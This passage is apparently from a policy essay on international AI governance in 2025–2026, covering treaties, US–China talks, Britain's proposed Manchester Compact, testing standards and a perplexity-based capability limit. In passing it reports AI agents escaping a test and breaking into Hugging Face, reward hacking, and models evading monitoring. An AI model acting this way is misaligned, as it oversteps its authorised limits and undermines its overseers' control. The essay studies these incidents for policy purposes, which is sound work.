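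Countries that sign the treaty are not bound by it until they ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and it still lacked these more than a year after opening for signature. President Biden's government signed for the United States four months before Trump took office. Trump's government is unlikely to ratify the kind of treaty it says it rejects.

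### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of frontier companies, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points out that the statement did not specify the lines. An earlier statement signed by many of the same people proposed banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power or launch cyberattacks on their own. Transformer expected the appeal to achieve little because of American opposition. In early December 2026, governments were far from meeting the appeal's deadline.

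The UN had just created two weaker instruments. A panel of 40 scientists summarises the evidence on AI without recommending policies, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A yearly Global Dialogue brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

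This isolation does the United States little harm, because the panel cannot demand access to models and American companies make most of the ones it would want to study. The panel may still be useful to governments without their own experts, which otherwise depend on the companies or a foreign institute to explain the risks.

China prefers the UN to smaller groups of countries, but it has also proposed a body of its own. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and prevent a few countries and companies from monopolising it. In November, President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Pacific economies.

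The offer appeals to countries that cannot build frontier models and did not get to write the rules at Bletchley. It would also give China a leading role in an organisation based on its territory. The Action Plan had already complained that international efforts on AI had come under the influence of Chinese companies, so the United States is very unlikely to join. China's offer to share technology has become less convincing since October 2026, when China proposed export controls that would require a licence for its most advanced models.

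### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, have also held direct talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first dialogue on AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The promise was narrow, and it was probably easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

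Talks at the highest level resumed in September 2026. Catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's. After the summit, the United States nevertheless announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

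The incident channel could be the most useful result. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick call from Washington could prevent that, but only if Washington knew what had happened. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and federal law would not have required it to tell the government. The channel therefore needs a rule requiring companies to report escapes, at least those that reach foreign systems.

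Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks.

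All three versions are compatible with some commitment to human control, but they differ in scope. Bessent's applies only to the armed forces. China's applies to all AI, and "control" could include the political control over content that Chinese law already requires. Trump's is vague enough to mean almost anything. The 2024 promise covered a single decision and appeared in both governments' accounts. The new one might cover thousands of military decisions, but it has no agreed wording, so nobody could say with confidence that either country had broken it.

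Bessent's version is also somewhat at odds with the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which had refused to allow its model to be used in lethal autonomous warfare. The two do not strictly contradict each other, because the department objected to a supplier setting the limits, but China has some reason to ask what "involved" means.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, wants to bring the two sides together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker". In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, whose members include the United States, China, the EU and most other large economies.

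On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

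1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

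Transparency and independent checks would be fairly easy to turn into rules, since the EU and California already require some of this. Control is harder because nobody knows how to guarantee it for much more capable models. The principle does not specify what a developer must do if it cannot tell whether it could stop a model. Forbidding the developer to build the model would make the compact stricter than anything the United States or China has accepted, but the compact would add little if it only required the developer to try its best.

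#### The institute's letter

Burnham based his case on a four-page letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The government published it on the day he spoke. Its argument, as several news outlets reported it, has four steps:

1. Companies are using AI to build their next models, and this is accelerating.
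2. Recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", though how far the process will go is highly uncertain.
3. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and no reliable evidence suggests that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.
4. On the current course, AI's capabilities could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

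The directors wrote that they believed this conclusion but remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that they also wrote in the letter that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. If so, a government that waits for proof will get it too late to prevent the process from starting, which is an acute form of the Collingridge dilemma.

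The letter is good evidence about present capabilities and safeguards because the institute's staff test frontier models themselves and, unlike a company, the institute is not selling them. The forecast is a judgement, as the institute acknowledges. Burnham had asked the institute for its strongest concerns in time for his appearance before MPs, according to a Politico analysis that the Greek site Enikos relayed in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). A letter answering that request would naturally leave out reassuring evidence, so it should not be read as a balanced survey.

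A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions a few days earlier had made the subject more urgent for Burnham. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs the attackers had used AI tools, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack was a good reason to improve the government's defences, but it is weaker support for the letter's conclusion, because criminals using AI as a tool are a different problem from AI escaping its developer's control.

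#### Reactions and obstacles

Reactions in the first week ranged from hope to ridicule. The Week's round-up, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, quotes Robert Booth of The Guardian, who thought Burnham could soon shape the world's response and compared his ambition to Harold Macmillan's role between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a great deal of work. An unnamed Labour MP told Politico that Britain's approach was a mess and that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

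Under Macmillan, Britain helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over Cuba and both wanted a deal. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. Burnham admitted to The Economist that bringing them together "feels challenging", as Hornung reports in *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester* (2026).

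Burnham prefers a different precedent, the G20's work after the 2008 financial crisis. In his September speech to the UN, he recalled that small working groups had agreed on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The method worked for banks, but under conditions that Burnham does not yet have. Every large economy was suffering at the time, the American government wanted stricter rules for banks, and central bankers had been negotiating common standards since the 1970s.

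The timetable is another problem. He said that waiting until November 2027 would be too late, but Politico's sources did not expect a separate session on AI when Trump hosts the G20 in Miami in December 2026. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expected something like a speech in Miami and detailed talks only in 2027. Some British officials therefore have a two-stage plan. The first stage is a set of technical standards that the companies could largely police themselves, which the institute is due to propose before Miami. The second is a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expected the United States, China or both to resist.

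Britain is also asking other countries to accept principles that it has not made law itself. In September a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI act. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs international principles should come first, and that the government has no timetable for a bill. Putting international principles first is defensible, because a developer might withhold its models from a medium-sized market with unusual rules. But a British law requiring independent checks would have given other governments something concrete to copy.

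King Charles has pursued a gentler version of the same project, launching ten principles for responsible AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December before guests from the main American companies. The principles include human control and a "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" shared by developers and the businesses that deploy their models. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles were not intended as a basis for regulation. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute, who says Britain can hold such meetings partly because of royal glamour and partly because it is not competing with the United States and China. These advantages help Britain bring people together, but don't enable it to make anyone accept a limit.

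### Why broad agreements have been weak

A text that everyone signs can be no stricter than its most reluctant signatory will accept. In an example with invented scores, five countries negotiate a text whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. The United States would accept up to 2, China up to 3, and three smaller countries up to 6. All five would sign a text of strictness 2, but only the smaller countries would sign one of strictness 6.

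If those three countries have 10% of frontier AI development, the strict text achieves 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, while the weak one achieves 2 × 1 = 2. This is the argument for making almost any concession to keep the United States and China in the agreement. But if developers everywhere already meet a standard of 2, the weak text changes nothing, while the strict one still raises the standard by 4 for a tenth of the industry. Whether broad participation is worth the concessions therefore depends on whether the text requires anything developers don't already do.

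The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations committed governments to very little. The Council of Europe's treaty committed them to more, but its drafters included exceptions to attract signatures. Weak wording did not guarantee wide support. Two of the most important potential signatories declined to sign the Paris statement, even though it had no legal force.

Changes of government have made the problem worse. Sunak wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, but his successor, Keir Starmer, put more emphasis on growth. Three days after the Paris summit, Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the United States, Biden was interested in safety, but Trump focused on racing China. Each new leader could change direction with almost no consequences because no ratified treaty prevented it.

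Events can change a government's direction too. A British official told Politico that Burnham had not cared about AI when he took office, and his priorities shifted within four months. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Events since then partly support this. The Hugging Face break-in and the British cyberattack pushed leaders to act, but mostly towards more talks and voluntary promises. Either these incidents were too small or a crisis is not enough by itself. Waiting for a bigger crisis would be reckless, since some of the accidents governments are trying to prevent might leave no chance to learn from them.

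### Whether the summits achieve anything

The best evidence that the summits had an effect is the timing of companies' safety frameworks. Companies that signed the Seoul pledge had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the summit or as it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the summit. Europe and California have since written the requirement into law.

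The summits also left behind institutions. Bengio's report gives governments a common account of the science, and Britain's institute now has enough expertise to advise a prime minister and offer help to other countries. Sunak announced the institute before the summit and might have created it anyway, but the summit gave him a reason to prepare a new initiative.

Critics can point to the promise on testing models before release, which Sunak called a "landmark agreement". In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had been at Bletchley and was calling for embedded evaluators that same month. If a company that favours independent testing can withhold a model, a government cannot rely on access that it has no legal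 power to demand.

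## What the mix of approaches does to international standards

A government that cannot demand access to a model can still try to agree with other governments on how to test models. In September 2026 Burnham told the UN that Britain would use its G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. International standards for AI can mean at least five things, some much easier to agree on than others.

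| Kind of standard | Main source of material | Main obstacle | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and tests | Self-governance: companies' own evaluations, alongside those of government institutes | Acceleration: results can reveal what a country's best models can do | A shared vocabulary and guidance from a network of institutes |
| Management processes | Self-governance: safety frameworks | Precaution: the EU wants rules about products, not just organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 and a separate European standard |
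| Disclosure and incident reports | Precaution: duties in the EU, California and New York | Self-governance: companies guard secrets and fear lawsuits | A G7 questionnaire and a voluntary US definition of an incident |
| Capability limits | Self-governance: if-then commitments | Acceleration: a limit costs the leader most | Proposals |
| Verification | Precaution: the EU's power to inspect models | Acceleration: governments treat models as national assets | Separate reviews on terms that companies help to set |

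### Terms, tests and management

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write voluntary standards for most industries. They formed their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so American, Chinese and European experts work on the same texts. The committee wrote a 2022 vocabulary that defines more than 100 terms, as well as ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the EU found unsuitable for its AI Act.

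SC 42 is the nearest thing to a worldwide forum for AI standards, but an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 in that time. This matters a great deal for a test of hacking ability, though little for a definition of "training data".

China also writes its own standards and had nearly 200 "key" ones for AI by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A national standard can copy an international one, so the number is weak evidence that China is diverging from international standards.

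Government institutes have moved faster on tests for frontier models. In November 2024 a network of AI safety institutes was launched with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. One aim, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* on the launch, was to avoid "a patchwork of global governance". By then the American, British and Singaporean institutes had piloted a joint test on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how much differences in method alone would change the results. Later joint tests covered several languages and AI agents.

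Testing institutes can report very different results for the same model depending on how many attempts they allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20% success rate. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record 89%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even though they tested it on the same task.

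In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also suited an American government that disliked talk of safety, and the United States remained a member. The network finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

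This work has survived three changes of government in its leading members, probably because countries can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable. But the measurements are becoming less reliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that models' ability to help with AI research is growing rapidly and getting harder to measure. If every new model passed a common test, governments could no longer use it to identify which models to worry about.

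### Disclosure and incident reports

The G7 countries have a common questionnaire for AI developers, based on a code of conduct they agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since February 2025. Developers describe how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Readers can compare a Japanese company with an American one, but answering is voluntary and nobody checks whether the answers are true.

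Incident reporting first needs a shared definition of an incident. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the OECD's incident monitor, whose count of AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of that increase reflects journalists' growing interest in AI.

Three American agencies offered a more useful definition on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's agents reaching the internet that May would both count, although neither clearly triggered a legal duty to report in California or the EU.

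The definition leaves out agents that follow an attacker's instructions. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and a company's agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. That makes sense for studying loss of control, but a hospital whose records leaked would want a report either way. Reporting beyond existing legal duties is also voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The United States therefore has a broad definition but no duty to report under it, while California and the EU require reporting under narrower definitions. An international standard could require reporting under the broad definition.

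Companies would resist if their reports became evidence against them, as OpenAI's disclosures did in California. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies have to hand over, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A careless company would then have less reason to keep quiet, but regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found.

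Incident reports show little about how fast a company is developing AI. To track that pace, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures, which will be much more informative if competitors publish theirs using the same definitions.

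### Verification

A shared test is of limited use to a government that has to take the developer's word for the result. The most thorough outside checks so far rely on companies' cooperation. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. That aim is reasonable, but a foreign regulator then has to trust METR's judgement on a question METR itself found highly uncertain.

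Governments can also block safety tests. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute in September, but the decision may not have been its own. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

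Mutual recognition, where one government relies on a check that another has made, could make verification easier for companies to accept. If ten governments each sent three evaluators, 30 outsiders would learn a company's secrets, but if they all accepted one team's findings, only three would. The Australian committee suggests that companies training models abroad could meet Australia's planned requirements through the network of institutes, which would give the network's guidance some legal force for the first time. The arrangement would depend on the institutes having access, which Britain's may have lost for a time at Washington's request.

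### What Britain will take to Miami

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to propose standards for international discussion before the G20's Miami summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, suggests what they are likely to contain. The institute thinks that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that current safety practices have fallen behind. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it does not seek to impose requirements. Its focus on the development stage suits the Hugging Face case better than rules that start to apply when a model goes on sale.

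At a meeting in North Carolina in September, G20 members, including China and Russia, unanimously backed the American-drafted Carolina Principles, which leaders are due to adopt at the December summit. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that, under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider what is lost by delaying useful products.

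Voluntary British standards are compatible with these principles, but a law making those standards compulsory for all frontier developers would be harder to reconcile with the principles. The principles may not constrain anyone much, though. About two months after the meeting, the government of Australia, a G20 member, proposed mandatory standards for frontier AI companies and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them.

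### Three routes to convergence

Governments can end up with similar rules without negotiating them, for example when legislators copy the same company documents, as California, New York and the EU did with safety frameworks. GovAI finds that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require companies to send to officials. A company could therefore write one analysis and adapt it for each regulator. But these rules mostly standardise the topics companies cover, since each company still chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

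Companies can also bring laws closer together by lobbying. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ operations to the EU's 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This is some evidence against the charge that the company only wants rules that hurt others.

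#### The Brussels effect

Companies may also follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. In her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Anu Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen. Frontier AI meets them unevenly:

- **A market too large to abandon.** The EU has about 450 million people, so leaving for good would be expensive. But companies can stay away for a while, as Apple and Meta did when they held back AI products from Europe in 2024.
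- **The capacity to enforce rules.** The AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff.
- **The will to set strict rules.** The EU kept its duties for the most advanced models on schedule but postponed those for high-risk uses.
- **A target that cannot move away.** The duties apply to anyone who sells in the EU, so moving a headquarters doesn't help. Keeping a model for internal use might.
- **A product that is costly to split.** Companies must find it cheaper to follow one rule worldwide than to make a separate version for Europe.

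Whether the last condition holds depends on the duty. Training a frontier model is so expensive that nobody will train a second one for Europe. If a developer tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons and protects its weights to satisfy the EU, people in Brazil benefit too. But a developer can easily change a chatbot's filters or switch off a feature only for European users. It can also send a confidential safety report to Brussels without sharing it with other governments. The Brussels effect should therefore spread safety work done before release more than it spreads restrictions on use or information for regulators.

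California may have a similar influence, since most leading developers are based there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

#### The WTO rule

International trade law also favours common standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade generally requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. In 2002 Peru used this rule to win a challenge to an EU regulation that let only one species be sold as sardines, when an international standard allowed others.

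The rule will do less for frontier AI. It covers goods, such as a medical device that contains AI, but a chatbot used over the internet is probably a service, and WTO law on standards is looser for services. The EU could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting people from a dangerous product, which is roughly why it rejected the standard. Because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, a country that loses a dispute can also block the result by appealing.

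The rule could weaken protection where it does apply. A regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary trade barrier, while a stricter regulation is easier to challenge. If countries agree on a lax standard, exporters can use it against any government that wants more protection.

### The two-bloc game

Progress toward common international standards is slow or partial because large powers disagree about whose standard to use. Suppose two blocs each have their own test for dangerous hacking ability. Both would gain from a common test, but the bloc whose test was chosen would gain more because its companies already use it.

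| Outcome | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's test | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's test | 2 | 3 |
| Separate tests, if going alone is worth little | 0 | 0 |
| Separate tests, if going alone is worth more | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When separate tests are worth 0, the blocs will agree on a common one. If A insists on its own test, B gets 2 by accepting it and 0 by refusing. B will resent this but has no reason to abandon the common test later, whereas each company in the pause game did better by breaking an agreement.

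When going alone is worth 2.5 to each side and accepting the other's test is worth only 2, A and B keep separate tests.

Compensation can sometimes make a deal possible. A common test gives the blocs 5 in total, with 3 going to A and 2 to B. If separate tests were worth 2.2 to each, they would give the blocs only 4.4. A could then offer B something worth 0.5, such as the chair of the standards committee or earlier access to models, and both would have 2.5. Once separate tests are worth 2.5 or more to each bloc, a common test no longer produces a surplus that A could use to compensate B.

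State-directed acceleration gives countries more reason to set standards on their own. When the United States exports packages of its chips and models, or China spreads its open-weight models, more countries use the exporter's technology and can adopt its tests, so it needs the other power's approval less. Governments that expect the winner of the AI race to set the world's standards also have a reason to delay agreeing on them until they have won.

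But the United States may never feel far enough ahead of China to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), the researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead the country would need. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

The American fear of falling behind China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead might shrink less than people expect. The estimate depends on how much China gains by following, which is hard to measure. But if it is roughly right, accepting a common test that delayed some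 American models would reduce the American lead by less than the US government thinks.

The table's numbers also leave out accidents. If separate tests raised the risk of a cross-border accident enough to lower each bloc's expected payoff by 1, going alone would be worth 1.5 instead of 2.5, and B would accept A's test again. Good evidence of danger can therefore make agreement easier even if trust between the blocs doesn't increase.

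### Drezner's four outcomes

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the kind of international standard governments get depends mainly on the great powers, which he defines as governments with very large domestic markets. For AI, these are the United States, the EU and China.

| | Other countries mostly agree with the great powers | Other countries mostly disagree with them |
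|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree with one another** | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards | Sham standards |

SC 42's vocabulary is close to harmonised, since adopting a definition requires little of anyone. The G7 questionnaire is closer to a club standard, because a few rich countries designed it and invited others to follow, though the club is incomplete without China.

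Countries already have competing rules on what chatbots may say, and neither the United States nor the EU would accept China's "core socialist values" requirement. Tests of AI models' hacking ability could also diverge if Chinese and American institutes never compare their methods.

Sham standards are agreements that governments sign but do not enforce. The promise from Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is the best candidate for this label, since it has no agreed wording, test or inspector. The Carolina Principles could be another if Australia's case is typical.

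Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a framework centred on the UN to overcome fragmentation. Drezner's theory suggests that this would reduce fragmentation only if the great powers already wanted similar rules, because adding members does not remove a disagreement between the largest ones. But the framework would give smaller countries a say in rules that a smaller group of countries would otherwise write for them.

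Britain and Canada are trying something smaller through a renewed partnership, set out in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It includes work on "interoperable" AI security standards, which are similar enough for each country to recognise the other's. Neither country has a large enough market to impose them on others, so the partnership is not yet a club in Drezner's sense. It could become the core of one if the EU or the United States accepted the same standards.

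Drezner's theory is weak here because it treats governments as the main actors. If the leading companies agreed on a measure and published their results, governments might adopt that measure for lack of a better one.

### Why a limit is harder than a test

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

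Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave the right token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/4 the second, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over 2.8 tokens at each step.

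Developers measure loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be.

A good reason to base a limit on perplexity is that it might reveal abilities nobody thought to test for, whereas a test for biological weapons can detect only a danger someone has anticipated. Perplexity also keeps falling after models have mastered the usual benchmarks.

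Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December and published the company's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the numbers behind his main objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
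|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made over that period.

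Kaplan also worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, an agent can learn to pursue a high score rather than do what its developers want, which METR thinks is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a delay before companies use a new model internally. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

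Loss is also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI reported its loss on its own internal code, which no competitor can use. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same loss can mean different things. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. That seems right, if the third party kept the dataset secret so that nobody could train on it.

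Preventing cheating would be harder. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and some legitimate changes to training might also raise perplexity.

A limit would also let unused progress build up, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies could apply all at once when it ended. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, applying six months of progress at once would make training about 2.4 times as efficient. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the delay would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on better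 pretraining methods.

Most of these flaws would be tolerable in a test. If perplexity doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, an institute can report it next to other scores. But a limit requires a particular company to stop, so that company will contest the measurement, look for ways around it and ask why a more capable rival may continue. The parties also have to agree on the limit's level, the milestone that allows them to pass it and a referee. Pachocki suggested that replacing today's monitoring of models' written reasoning could be a milestone, but he set no first limit and named no referee.

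An international limit would be even harder to establish, because the leading bloc would reach it first and lose the most from it. That bloc probably also has the most to gain from acting alone.

### A low floor or no floor

A weak test can do harm if governments adopt it and do nothing more. The largest companies have the most experts to send to committees and an incentive to standardise what they already do. A court or regulator may later treat compliance as proof that a company was careful. SC 42's pace suggests that a bad standard could last for years.

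David Sacks makes a different complaint about incumbents in his latest charge of regulatory capture. He argues that Amodei's proposals impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*. He is right up to a point, since a €10 million audit costs 0.02% of a €50 billion turnover but 10% of a €100 million one. Exempting small companies solves this, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

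The two complaints conflict to some extent. A standard that only describes what large companies already do will cost them little and may protect nobody, while one that is expensive for small companies may be expensive because it requires real work. Critics should look at what a proposed standard would make Google or OpenAI do that they do not already do.

Supporters of a low minimum standard reply that the alternative is usually no minimum at all. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 1, 2 and 5, and governments agree on a minimum of 2. If the weakest developer rises to 2 and the others stay where they are, the total rises from 8 to 9. But if the strictest developer also decides that the minimum is enough and drops from 5 to 3, the total falls to 7. Anthropic's removal of its implied pause shows that a company can lower its own standards when competitors do less.

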